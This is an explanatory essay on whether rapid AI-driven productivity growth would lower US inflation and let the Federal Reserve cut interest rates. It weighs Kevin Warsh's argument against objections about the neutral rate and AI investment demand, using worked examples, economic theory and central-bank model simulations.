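# Would rapid AI productivity gains lower inflation and interest rates?

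## The claim that AI will lower inflation, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may let people produce more per hour of work. Productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per hour, and economists disagree about how a fast, AI-driven rise would affect inflation and interest rates. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) in May 2026, has argued that AI will bring inflation down and so let the Fed set lower interest rates. Several of his colleagues doubt it. Companies' heavy spending on data centres, chips and power is raising some prices now, and an economy that grows faster for many years usually needs higher interest rates.

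Each time the Fed sets its interest rate, it has to judge, at least implicitly, whether AI will lower inflation. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, pointed out that by October 2026 inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for almost six years. The Fed had raised its rate in September, to between 3.75% and 4%. A chair who expects AI to bring inflation down has less reason to raise the rate again.

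Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: how AI affects the prices of particular things, how it affects inflation, and how it affects the interest rate the Fed ought to set. Software can get cheaper without changing inflation, and lower inflation can coexist with a higher interest rate.

### What a central bank does

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate called the policy rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a group of Federal Reserve (Fed) officials, sets a target range for it. Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed's *How We Conduct Monetary Policy* describes how the policy rate serves those goals. When the FOMC raises the rate, other interest rates tend to follow, so mortgages and business loans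 cost more. Households and firms then spend less, and weaker demand makes it harder for firms to raise prices and leads them to hire fewer people. Lowering the rate has the opposite effects.

Because all this takes time, the FOMC has to set the rate for the economy it expects some way ahead. A forecast about AI can therefore affect its decision.

Since 2012, the FOMC has defined stable prices as inflation of 2% a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers what households buy. At that rate, a basket of goods that costs $100 today would cost about $122 in ten years, and the Fed would consider its goal met. The Cleveland Fed's *Why Does the Fed Care about Inflation?* gives two reasons for not aiming for zero. A little inflation reduces the risk of falling prices, and it lets employers reduce the real value of wages in bad times without cutting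 pay in dollars.

The Fed's 2% target applies when inflation is too low as well as when it is too high. If AI pushed inflation down to 1%, the Fed would have to lower its interest rate to bring inflation back up. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) states that monetary policy is the main determinant of inflation over the longer run. So AI could move inflation for some years, but a Fed that does its job would eventually return it to 2%. Any lasting effect of AI would have to be on the interest rate that keeps inflation at 2%.

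### Cheaper goods and lower inflation

Warsh calls AI "disinflationary", which does not imply that grocery bills will fall. Disinflation is a fall in the inflation rate while prices still rise, whereas deflation is a fall in the general level of prices. The St. Louis Fed's *Inflation, Disinflation and Deflation* (2023) illustrates the difference with a basket that costs $10 after a year of 4% inflation. A rise to $10.30 over the next year is disinflation, because inflation has slowed to 3%, while a fall to $9.90 is deflation.

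A relative price is the price of one good compared with others, and it can change a lot while inflation stays the same. According to Levin, personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7% in price in a year because AI companies have bought up so much of the memory industry's capacity. That is a change in a relative price, whereas general inflation is a sustained rise in prices across the economy.

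A one-time fall in some prices can look like a lasting fall in inflation for a while. Suppose AI cuts the price of services that make up 5% of household spending by 20%. The overall price index ends up 1% lower than it would have been, so inflation that year is 1% instead of 2%. The next year it returns to 2%, unless those services get cheaper again. Meanwhile, households spend the money they save on other things. The Cleveland Fed's *Rising Relative Prices or Inflation* (2008) makes this argument about expensive oil. When people pay more for petrol, they have less to spend elsewhere, other relative prices fall, and average inflation returns to whatever rate monetary policy supports. The same reasoning applies in reverse when software gets cheaper.

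Warsh has relied on the same distinction when it helped him explain price increases. In July 2026 he told senators that AI spending would probably raise measured prices over the following year, but that a one-time change in prices was not necessarily inflationary, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). That is reasonable, but it also implies that a one-time drop in prices is not lasting disinflation.

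A supply shock is an unexpected change in how much the economy can produce at a given cost. It can be unfavourable, as when the oil price jumps, or favourable, as it would be if an AI system suddenly halved the time office workers spend on paperwork. Warsh has in mind a favourable shock of this kind.

### The claim at its strongest

In *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed published the November before his nomination as Fed chair, Warsh (2025) called AI "a significant disinflationary force". He urged the Fed to drop the "dogma" that inflation comes from an economy growing too much and workers earning too much. In an interview the next month, he described AI as the most productivity-enhancing wave "of our lifetimes" and suggested that it could be "structurally disinflationary" in the way the internet was (*Trump's Fed chair pick argues there's one key reason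 to lower rates*, 2026). He has since said more about AI's risks, but his 2025 claim is the one worth testing because it is the clearest.

AI could lower inflation by slowing the growth of unit labour cost, the wages a firm pays per unit of output. Unit labour cost rises by wage growth minus productivity growth. If pay goes up 4% a year and productivity 2%, unit labour cost goes up 2%, which is consistent with a 2% inflation target. If AI raises productivity growth to 3% and pay still goes up 4%, unit labour cost goes up only 1%, and firms that compete for customers can raise their prices more slowly. The St. Louis Fed applies the same rule of thumb to a productivity slowdown, saying that if productivity growth fell from 1% a year to 0.5%, inflation would tend to rise by about half a percentage point, other things equal, unless the central bank offset it.

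Faster productivity growth also raises potential output, the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) stresses that potential output is not a hard ceiling. A bakery built for 1,000 loaves a day can bake 1,100 for a while on overtime, but each extra loaf costs more. An economy running above its potential risks higher inflation for much the same reason. If AI gives the bakery a better oven, it can bake 1,100 loaves a day without overtime. The difference between actual and potential output is called the output gap.

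The claim has force when a productivity gain goes unnoticed. A central bank that overlooks the new oven will see 1,100 loaves, conclude that the economy is overheating, and raise interest rates. People would then lose jobs and pay even though the economy was not overheating. Warsh's favourite precedent is Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chair in the 1990s suspected that official statistics were missing a productivity boom and persuaded his colleagues to hold off on raising rates.

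Warsh's op-ed also makes a separate argument for lower interest rates, which is that the Fed could shrink its large bond holdings and use the room this creates to lower rates. He also wrote that inflation comes from government spending and printing too much, which, taken literally, gives AI a smaller role. In an example from the Cleveland Fed's essay on relative prices, the public's demand for money grows 3% a year, the central bank creates 5% more, and prices rise by the difference, 2%. If AI-driven growth raised the growth in money demand to 4%, inflation would fall to 1%, but only if the central bank kept creating 5%. A central bank that wanted 2% inflation would create 6%. On this view, AI makes low inflation easier to achieve, but the Fed still chooses the inflation rate.

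### Four steps, each of which can fail

Between "AI makes workers more productive" and "the Fed should lower its rate" lie four separate claims:

1. AI raises productivity across the whole economy.
2. It does so before, or faster than, it raises demand.
3. The lower costs reach inflation as a whole.
4. Lower inflation justifies a lower policy rate.

A tool that saves a programmer an hour raises national productivity only if the hour goes into something useful, and only in proportion to how much of the economy's work resembles programming. Firms also have to reorganise. The economist Martin Baily expects this to be slow because managers have to learn what the technology is good for and then train their staff (interviewed in Wiseman 2026, *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*). US productivity growth has been strong lately, at about 2.4% a year against 1.5% in the 2010s, but the pickup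 began before most companies had adopted AI, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

Even if the gains are real, they may come late. A data centre needs chips, electricians and power long before its users save any time. In May 2026 Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued that the right response to a productivity surge depends on whether people expect it (Axios, *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*, 2026). A surprise surge raises supply before people spend more, which leaves some room to lower rates. When everybody expects the boom and share prices already reflect it, the Fed should watch for inflation.

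The effect on inflation also depends on who gets the gain. In the example above, productivity growth rose to 3% while pay rises stayed at 4%. If pay instead rises 5%, unit labour cost rises 2% again and the disinflation disappears. Workers are equally well off in both cases, because their pay rises three points faster than prices. Warsh may therefore be right about the "significant increases in real take-home wages" he also promised, but wrong about inflation. Firms could also keep the savings as profit, in which case neither prices nor pay would change much. And if AI makes only certain services cheaper, the result may be a change in relative prices whose effect on the inflation rate fades within a year or two.

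The last step is probably the easiest to get wrong, although it looks the safest. It depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A loan at 5% has a real rate of 2% when people expect prices to rise 3%. The benchmark for policy is the neutral rate, or r*, the real interest rate at which the economy runs at its potential with stable inflation. If r* is 1%, the Fed slows the economy by holding the real policy rate at 2% and speeds it up by holding the rate at zero.

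Nobody can observe r* directly, so economists infer it from its effects. The six estimates for late 2025 in the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) ranged from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. The FOMC's own estimate is near the low end of that range. In March 2026, its median member put the longer-run policy rate at 3.1%, which leaves 1.1% after subtracting 2% inflation.

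Suppose the 1.1% figure is correct and the policy rate is 3.1%. If AI lowers expected inflation from 2% to 1%, the real rate rises to 2.1% even though the Fed hasn't changed its policy rate. So far Warsh's logic holds, and the Fed should cut. But if the same boom has raised r* to 2.1%, a policy rate of 3.1% is exactly right. Once inflation returns to its 2% target, the policy rate should be 4.1%, one point higher than before AI.

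With inflation above target, any disinflation would first bring it back to 2%. That would remove the reason for holding the policy rate above neutral, but would not justify going below neutral. A return to neutral could still mean a cut from the late-2026 rate. Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics made a similar point about the 1990s in *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates*. He said recognising the boom helped Greenspan's Fed refrain from raising rates, but "it wasn't an argument for cutting rates into accommodative territory".

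### The two main replies

One reply is that demand from the AI build-out is already raising the prices of chips, electricity and construction labour, while the productivity gains that might offset these increases remain uncertain. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, has called it "risky" to count on future productivity to solve present inflation, and Fed governor Lisa Cook has pointed to about $1.5 trillion of announced data-centre investment, according to Axios.

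The other is that faster growth raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that balances saving and investment, because firms borrow more to invest and households save less when they expect to earn more. Fed governor Michael Barr made this argument in a February 2026 speech and concluded, as Wiseman reported, that the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason to lower policy rates. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) also projects interest rates above their average of the past decade, partly because of federal debt and partly because of faster productivity growth.

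These replies are separate objections, though people often raise them together. The argument from demand is an objection to step two and concerns the next few years. It would be much weaker if the build-out slowed or the productivity gains arrived early. The argument from the neutral rate is an objection to step four, and someone can make it while accepting Warsh's first three steps. It also gets stronger the more right he is about AI, since a bigger and longer boom would raise r* further.

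Economic theory and model simulations can show when each side would be right. Statistical studies of past technology shocks, and the histories of electrification and the 1990s computer boom, show what happened to prices and interest rates when productivity growth sped up. Research on globalization and online shopping is relevant to step three because both made many goods cheaper, and economists have measured how much that affected overall inflation. Evidence on AI itself comes from US productivity and price data, surveys, bond prices, and central banks' decisions so far.

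## Theory: how faster productivity growth moves prices and interest rates

### Costs, pay and profit margins

Over a year or more, prices tend to follow what firms spend to produce each unit, and the largest part of that is usually labour. A rough accounting rule is:

inflation = wage growth − productivity growth + change in profit margins

Suppose wages rise 3.5% a year and productivity rises 1.5%. Unit labour costs then rise 2%, and so do prices if profit margins are steady. If AI doubles productivity growth to 3% before wages respond, unit labour costs and prices rise only 0.5%.

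Quarterly data are volatile, so one good quarter is weak evidence of a trend. In the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9% and productivity at 4.9%, so unit labour costs fell 1.9%. Three quarters later, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), pay was rising 2.6%, productivity 1.4% and unit labour costs 1.2%. Slow growth in unit labour costs also doesn't guarantee low inflation. Unit labour costs rose 1.2% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, yet consumer prices rose about 3% that year. In *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, the Fed's vice chair, Jefferson (2026), attributed the lack of progress on inflation mainly to tariffs. "Profit margins" in the rule covers everything in a price apart from labour, including import taxes and bought-in parts.

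Profit margins matter especially for AI. In *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (2026), New York Fed economist Lenzu points out that most studies of firms using AI measure productivity by revenue. A firm that uses AI to write better advertisements and then charges more will look more productive in such a study, even though its cost per unit hasn't changed. Lenzu also cites early evidence that firms use AI more in marketing and customer support than in production.

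Firms could in principle keep the whole gain. In the example, they would keep raising prices 2% a year while unit labour costs rose 0.5%. If labour costs started at 60% of the price, they would fall below 52% after ten years. A technology that replaces workers could make that possible, but it would be a very large shift. Competition usually forces firms to give up some of the gain before then.

Firms pass on the gains from faster productivity growth through lower prices or higher pay. Pay tends to respond slowly because employers and workers treat past raises as normal, and many firms review pay only once a year. Suppose productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 3% a year, while wage growth is 3.5% in the first year, then 4%, 4.5% and 5%. Growth in unit labour costs, which is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth, falls from 2% to 0.5%, then rises to 1%, 1.5% and 2%. If prices follow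 these costs, inflation also returns to 2%, but the price level stays about 3% lower than it would have been.

Wage growth need not reach 5%, however. If wages rose 3.5% a year and prices rose 0.5%, real pay would still grow 3%, in line with productivity. That could continue indefinitely if the central bank accepted 0.5% inflation. A Fed with a 2% target would instead lower interest rates until wages and prices rose faster. Under an inflation target, the lower inflation therefore lasts only until pay catches up, and a determined central bank would try to shorten that period.

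### Expected income and the neutral rate

Faster growth also makes people want to spend more now. A couple who expect their income to grow 3% a year instead of 1.5% will expect to earn about 16% more in ten years than they had thought, which gives them a reason to buy a bigger house now. If many couples do this before the economy can build the bigger houses, prices rise. A higher interest rate leads some of them to wait.

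Economists summarise this in a formula for the neutral rate:

neutral rate = impatience + coefficient × expected growth of consumption

Impatience is the return people require for postponing spending even when they expect no growth. The coefficient measures how much they dislike having less now and more later. With impatience of 0.5%, a coefficient of one and expected consumption growth of 1.5% a year, the neutral rate is 2%. If expected growth doubles to 3%, the neutral rate rises to 3.5%.

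With 2% inflation, the neutral policy rate in this example rises from 4% to 5.5%. If the Fed kept its rate at 4%, it would be stimulating the economy, because its rate would be 1.5 percentage points below neutral. Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, used this reasoning in the late 1990s to argue that a lasting increase in productivity growth required higher real rates (Wolman 2026, *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*).

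The formula is more reliable for the direction of the change in the neutral rate than for its size. The economist Jordi Galí sets the coefficient to one in his teaching slides, *The Basic New Keynesian Model* (2015). With a coefficient of a half, the neutral rate in the example would rise by 0.75 percentage points, and with a coefficient of two it would rise by 3. Galí's value for impatience is about 4% a year, which on its own would put the neutral rate well above most current estimates for the United States. The formula also leaves out firms' demand for funds to invest, which Jefferson gives as another reason for the neutral rate to rise.

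There is some evidence against this theory. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, made four daily estimates of the neutral rate from bond prices and added up the changes in the three days around each major AI model release. The estimates should have risen if investors had reasoned as in the formula, but all four fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the first half of the decade. That fits the view of Kevin Warsh and the former Fed governor Stephen Miran, which, as Christensen and Rudebusch interpret it, implies a lower neutral rate because supply keeps running ahead of demand. But many estimates of the neutral rate rose by about one percentage point over the same years, and neither AI news nor news about government debt accounts for most of that rise. Because the data cover so few years and the estimates have so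 much error, the result is a reason to be less confident in the formula, but it is too weak to reverse the formula's prediction.

### The textbook model, step by step

Central banks usually analyse these questions with a New Keynesian model, in which households plan their spending ahead and firms change their prices only occasionally. In the basic version, output rises above potential when the real interest rate is below neutral, and inflation rises when output is above potential or firms expect it to be. Productivity therefore affects inflation only through the gap between the actual real rate and the neutral one. The same improvement in technology can raise or lower inflation, depending on what people expect to happen next.

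The first case is a productivity gain that fades. In Galí's version, total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how efficiently firms use labour and capital together, rises 1% and then loses a tenth of the remaining gain each quarter.

1. Households can see that the good times won't last. They expect to consume a little less each quarter from then on, so they save part of the windfall.
2. More saving lowers the neutral rate. With Galí's numbers it falls by 0.4 percentage points at an annual rate.
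3. Only a quarter of firms can change their prices in any given quarter, so prices don't fall far enough at once for customers to buy everything firms could now produce. Firms meet demand with fewer hours of work, and output falls short of potential.
4. Inflation falls, and the central bank lowers its policy rate.

So far this is Warsh's case. Now let the gain grow. In the AEA's *Foundations for the New Keynesian Model II* (2022), a lecture from the American Economic Association's teaching programme, technology improves by 1% straight away and by another quarter of a percent over the following quarters. That small extra rise is enough to turn the result round:

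1. Households expect to be richer later and want to spend some of it now.
2. The neutral rate rises, by 0.8 percentage points at an annual rate.
3. The central bank follows a rule that reacts only to inflation, so it raises its rate by less than the neutral rate has risen. Policy is too loose, people work longer hours to meet the demand, and output rises above potential.
4. Inflation goes up.

The favourable technology shock raised inflation because the central bank's rule did not raise the policy rate as much as the neutral rate rose. If it had, inflation would not have changed. In a speech in Reykjavík, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of…* (2026), St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem used the same two cases to explain why persistent productivity gains may call for a higher policy rate.

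An important weakness of the basic model is that wages rise as soon as workers become more productive, so it lacks the lag that produced all the disinflation in the unit-labour-cost example. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), by New York Fed president John Williams, uses his bank's larger model, in which both wages and prices adjust slowly. In these simulations, faster productivity growth lowers inflation for a sustained period. Inflation falls more if people recognise the faster growth gradually, because they treat each year's gain as a one-off and don't spend ahead of it. If they recognise it at once, the effect on inflation is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and real interest rates rise immediately.

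People have usually been slow to notice changes in trend productivity growth. Williams shows that productivity growth over a year has swung between −2% and 7%, around an average of just over 2%, so a change of one percentage point in the trend is hard to see. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers made its largest cut of the 1970s to its estimate of trend growth in 1979, many years after the productivity slowdown had begun. Standard models also give a reason to think recognition is slow. If everyone immediately saw faster growth coming, the models would predict a slump, because people who feel richer would work less and higher real interest rates would reduce investment, but actual productivity booms have not brought such a slump.

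This is probably Warsh's best theoretical support. For several years after productivity growth speeds up unnoticed, inflation could be lower and the neutral rate not much higher. But people have noticed AI, and Musalem observes that investors and firms already expect large gains that have yet to appear in the national productivity data. Simulations in the Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) support Austan Goolsbee's argument that a surge people expect leaves no room for lower rates.

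### A higher level or faster growth

Economists who discuss AI often say that a one-time gain in the level of productivity has a different effect from lasting faster growth, but they don't always mean the same thing by a one-time gain. Musalem says it lowers the neutral rate, while Lenzu says in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, that it raises the neutral rate for a time. Both are right, because Musalem is describing a gain that fades and Lenzu is describing one that arrives gradually and stays.

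The formula covers both if we apply it to what people expect from today onwards. The table assumes that they foresee the whole path correctly and that the coefficient is one.

| Path of productivity, compared with its old trend | Expected growth from then on | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps 3%, then fades back | Slower than normal | Lower until the gain has gone |
| Jumps 3% and stays there | Normal | Unchanged |
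| Climbs to 3% higher over ten years, then grows as before | 0.3 points faster for ten years | 0.3 points higher for ten years |
| Grows 0.3 points a year faster for good | 0.3 points faster for good | 0.3 points higher for good |

Only the fading gain, in which productivity falls back to its old trend, lowers the neutral rate. It is an odd description of AI, because firms don't forget how to use software. It makes more sense after a good harvest, or after a recovery in which firms briefly worked their staff harder. An AI gain that spreads from firm to firm over a decade looks more like the third row.

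For the Fed, the third and fourth rows are nearly the same for a long time. A chair serves a four-year term, so a neutral rate that stays higher for ten years is effectively permanent for current policymakers. The two cases are also hard to tell apart as they happen. Lenzu notes that information technology added about one percentage point a year to US TFP growth for around a decade before the effect faded in the mid-2000s. The result was a higher level of TFP rather than permanently faster growth, but nobody could have established that in 1999.

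How much the neutral rate might rise depends on the size of the productivity gain. Lenzu contrasts economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of a gain of a few percent of GDP over a decade with models in which AI speeds up research. Faster research could keep growth higher permanently, because each discovery would help produce the next. Fed governor Michael Barr, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), cites an estimate that AI will raise annual TFP growth by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points over ten years. If consumption growth rose by as much and the coefficient were one, the neutral rate would also rise by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

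Barr adds that the gains from older inventions run out, so AI may be needed just to keep productivity growth near its historical average. In that case AI would do a great deal for living standards, but growth would be no faster than people were used to, and there would be little reason to expect lower inflation or a higher neutral rate. Other forces might hold the neutral rate down, such as workers saving more because they fear losing their jobs to AI, or profits going to rich households that save most of what they get.

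### The J-curve: costs before gains

The discussion so far has assumed that productivity only rises. In practice, a firm that buys an AI system has to clean up its data, retrain people and change who does what, so measured productivity dips before it climbs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers process 1,000 insurance claims a week. The firm moves five of them off claims to redesign the work around AI. The other 95 process 950 claims while the payroll stays the same, so the labour cost per claim rises about 5%. A year later, all 100 are back on claims and process 1,100 a week, so the labour cost per claim is 9% lower than at the start. Part of the initial fall in measured productivity occurs because the redesign is an investment, much like a new building, but statisticians don't count most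 of it as output. For the same reason, measured productivity growth overstates true growth when the investment pays off.

Barr cites research that found this pattern within US manufacturers, with losses soon after adoption and larger gains later for those that kept going. Lenzu concludes that AI lowers inflation in the short run only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the cost of labour, chips, power and other inputs.

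It's less clear that the dip itself raises prices much. The insurer has paid once for a redesign that it will use for years. If raising its fees would lose it customers, it may well cover the expense from profits, as it would for a new building. Demand from the AI build-out probably adds more to inflation, because many firms compete for the same programmers, electricians and chips before any of the extra output arrives.

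### What the inflation target settles

The Fed's target determines long-run inflation, so AI can change only the path inflation takes to the target and the interest rate needed to keep it there. Jefferson says prudent policy can also influence whether productivity gains raise or lower inflation along the way.

A policy rule proposed by the economist John Taylor in 1993 shows how the cost side and the demand side combine. It sets the policy rate equal to the neutral rate plus inflation, plus half the gap between inflation and its target, plus half the output gap. With a neutral rate of 2%, inflation at its 2% target and no output gap, the rule gives a policy rate of 4%. Suppose productivity growth then rises from 1.5% to 3%, as before, and for simplicity the output gap stays at zero.

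Suppose inflation drops to 0.5%. If nobody has noticed the faster growth, the neutral rate is still 2% and the rule gives a policy rate of 1.75%, a very large cut from 4%. If people have noticed and the neutral rate has risen to 3.5%, the rule gives 3.25%, a modest cut. If inflation falls only to 1%, perhaps because firms keep some of the savings, the higher neutral rate exactly offsets the lower inflation and the policy rate stays at 4%. Once wages have caught up and inflation is back at 2%, the rule gives 5.5%.

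People who expect AI to justify rate cuts and people who expect it to require higher rates could therefore both be right, a few years apart. They disagree about how much inflation will fall, how soon the neutral rate will rise, and how long the gap between the two might be, and theory doesn't settle any of these. Theory gives a much firmer answer about the long run. If growth is permanently faster and the formula is roughly right, the Fed could return to its old 4% policy rate for good only by accepting 0.5% inflation instead of 2%. Warsh's argument would then require a lower inflation target, which is different from what he has proposed.

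Jefferson argues that when people are confident inflation will return to 2%, a one-time change in prices is less likely to spread into wages and other prices, and the Fed has more room to wait while supply adjusts. This would help the Fed during a J-curve, provided people were still confident.

### Would low interest rates speed up AI adoption?

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue for low rates now, on the ground that cheap credit would bring the productivity gains forward. Firms have to pay for research, equipment and retraining before they earn anything from them, and more of these projects are worth doing when borrowing is cheap. More AI investment this year might lower costs and inflation a few years from now. Musalem accepts that monetary policy may be able to influence productivity this way and cites four papers on it, including Moran and Queralto (2018) and Fornaro and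 Wolf (2022).

But low rates would have to raise productivity a lot to offset the inflation they cause. Suppose they add half a percentage point to inflation for two years, leaving prices 1% higher. To undo that, they would have to raise the level of productivity by 1% on top of what AI would have delivered without them, and firms would have to pass the whole gain on to customers. Even at the top of the range Barr cites, AI's entire contribution to TFP in a year is less than 1%.

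Interest rates also don't seem to have held back the largest investors. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by more than 65% a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lenzu, when the policy rate was above 4%. These companies had paid for nearly all of it from their own earnings. They have borrowed heavily since late 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics, so rates probably matter more to them now. Rates have always mattered to smaller firms that need a loan to adopt new technology. But where chips and electricity are scarce, cheaper credit may mostly lead firms to bid more for them.

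Musalem replies that the argument takes "a lot of faith", both that AI will deliver faster growth and that the Fed's rate makes a meaningful difference to investment in AI. The argument also assumes that the public will keep expecting inflation to return to target while the Fed tolerates too much of it. If people stopped expecting that, lenders would demand higher long-term rates as compensation and investment would become more expensive, defeating the purpose of the low policy rate. He would rather restrain inflation first and lower the rate later if the productivity gains arrive.

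His reply depends a good deal on the starting rate of inflation. When he gave the speech, inflation was well above 2% and the job market was stable, so the risks he describes were real. If inflation were at target and many people were out of work, low rates would be justified without AI, and any extra investment in AI would be an added benefit.

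## Model simulations of an AI boom

Theory doesn't settle how far inflation would fall or how soon the neutral rate would rise, so economists at several central banks have used simulations to try to estimate both. They write equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave, add a productivity gain that resembles AI, and compute the paths of prices and interest rates. These simulations assume the gain rather than predict whether it will come, but they show which assumptions lead to lower interest rates and which to higher ones. In the work on AI, a handful of assumptions account for most of the disagreement.

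### Ten years of gains, expected or unexpected

The best-known simulation comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that central banks own. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, modelled the US economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. To decide how much AI would help each industry, they adapted an index that Felten and co-authors had published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

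1. Survey respondents judged whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could help with each of 52 abilities that jobs require. Every pairing got a score between 0 and 1.
2. The ten scores for an ability add up to its exposure, between 0 and 10.
3. An occupation's exposure is the average over the abilities, with more weight on those the job uses most.
4. An industry's exposure is the average over its occupations, with more weight on those that employ more of its workers.

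A job that relied three-quarters on an ability with exposure 8 and one-quarter on one with exposure 2 would score 6.5. Finance and insurance ranked near the top, and farming and transport near the bottom.

The index measures how closely AI relates to a job, not how much it helps the person doing it. Michaela Elfsbacka-Schmöller of the Bank of Finland pointed out in her conference comments on the paper, *Discussion* (2024), that a high score could mean a large gain in a worker's productivity or the loss of the job. Aldasoro and his co-authors treated all exposure as a gain.

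They then raised TFP growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, with more of the increase going to the more exposed industries. That leaves TFP about 16% higher. GDP is 35% higher in the long run, because better technology makes it worth installing more equipment and because each industry's cheaper output lowers costs for its customers.

The BIS simulation assumes a very large boom. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) puts the median estimate of AI's contribution to TFP growth at about 0.5 percentage points a year. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, cited in a BIS bulletin on emerging economies, is only 0.07 points a year. Philip Lane, the European Central Bank's chief economist, has said AI could add between 1.5 and more than 4 percentage points to euro area productivity growth, according to Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4%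 in 10 years* (2026). He apparently meant the total over ten years, which is 0.15 to more than 0.4 points a year. If the effects shrink in proportion, a gain of the median size would move inflation and interest rates about a third as much as in the BIS simulation.

In one of the simulation's two versions, households and firms don't expect productivity to keep rising, so they base their spending on current income. Firms can produce more, but demand lags behind, so inflation falls. The central bank, which follows a Taylor-type rule, lowers its policy rate. As incomes and investment catch up over the years, inflation rises moderately and the policy rate climbs above its starting level.

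In the other version, people foresee the whole boom. They want to spend some of their future income immediately, so inflation and the policy rate rise from the beginning. Output also grows more slowly at first, because the extra consumption leaves less for investment. The economy ends up in the same place in both versions.

Supporters of lower rates can cite the first version, but its rate cut is temporary, and the policy rate then rises above its pre-AI level. The full paper describes this as a possible "Goldilocks" scenario for central banks. AI would help bring inflation down while it was too high, and the later problem would be excess demand, which central banks can restrain by raising rates. However, the paper concludes that if people expect the boom, "policy rates need to rise rapidly already today".

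In *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (July 2024) judged the disinflationary outcome more likely, based on evidence from earlier technologies of this kind. Two years later, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and two other co-authors wrote that AI tends to raise inflation in standard models, because households spend ahead of the income they expect. They added that a household with no view about AI may still spend more when the shares it owns go up. AI firms' share of the US stock market's value had risen from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025. The four co-authors still thought the effect on inflation could be small or even negative if the boom exceeded expectations, or if workers saved more because they feared for their jobs.

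In his Rome speech *AI and monetary policy*, however, Lane (2026) called it "hardly realistic" to assume that people know the size and persistence of future productivity gains. People are also slow to change their spending habits, and few can be sure that AI will raise their own income. He said the early rise in inflation would be much smaller if people learned about the gains only as they arrived. That fits the New York Fed simulations, in which slow recognition of faster growth led to lower inflation.

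Both could be partly right, because some people may expect the boom while others don't. An investor may already be spending her gains from AI shares while an office worker saves in case he loses his job. The effect on inflation depends on how much each group's spending changes. The BIS model can't show this, because in it either everyone foresees the boom or no one does.

The effects also depend on which industry becomes more productive. In a reduced version of the model with three industries, Aldasoro and colleagues raised TFP by 10% in one industry at a time, or by a third of that in all three. Total output rose twice as much when the gain went to consumer goods as when it went to investment goods. When consumer goods become cheaper to make, that industry frees workers and materials that others can use to make machinery and parts, which add to the economy's capacity. A gain in making machinery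 lowers its price, which can lead producers to hold back production, so other industries get less new equipment than they otherwise might. The location of the gain mattered especially for the path of inflation. The exposure index mattered much less. It gave most industries similar gains, and an industry's exposure was a poor guide to how much its output eventually grew.

### When the optimism comes first

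Unlike the BIS simulation, the AI boom began with people expecting a productivity gain rather than with the gain itself. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan simulated that case in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026). In their simulation, households and firms learn today that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters, but until then the economy can produce no more than before.

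When households hear that AI will raise productivity, they expect higher incomes and spend some of the increase in advance. Firms invest a little more to prepare for the new technology. Output grows faster, inflation rises, and the Fed raises its policy rate. What happens in the fourth quarter depends on whether the news was true.

If the gains arrive, potential output rises and inflation falls back towards 2%. The Fed can then lower its rate from the level it had reached, while investment keeps growing quickly because the new technology makes it more profitable.

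If the expected productivity gains don't arrive, output and investment growth drop sharply. People realise they are poorer than they had thought and cut back. Inflation still stays high, because the extra capacity never came and some of the price pressure from the optimistic year persists. The Fed keeps its rate above normal even though growth is weak.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also simulated a case in which the gains do arrive but the Fed holds its rate constant. Output and inflation jump by much more in the first year. When the gains arrive, they raise the neutral rate, so the unchanged policy rate stimulates the economy more than before and inflation stays above 2%. This is a reason for the Fed not to wait for AI to bring inflation down, because in this model even a real boom doesn't undo the damage from keeping the policy rate too low in the meantime.

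In the St. Louis Fed simulation, the central bank raises interest rates first and cuts them later, the reverse of the order in the BIS model with unexpected gains. Cutting first in the St. Louis Fed simulation would be even looser policy than holding the rate constant, which already kept inflation too high.

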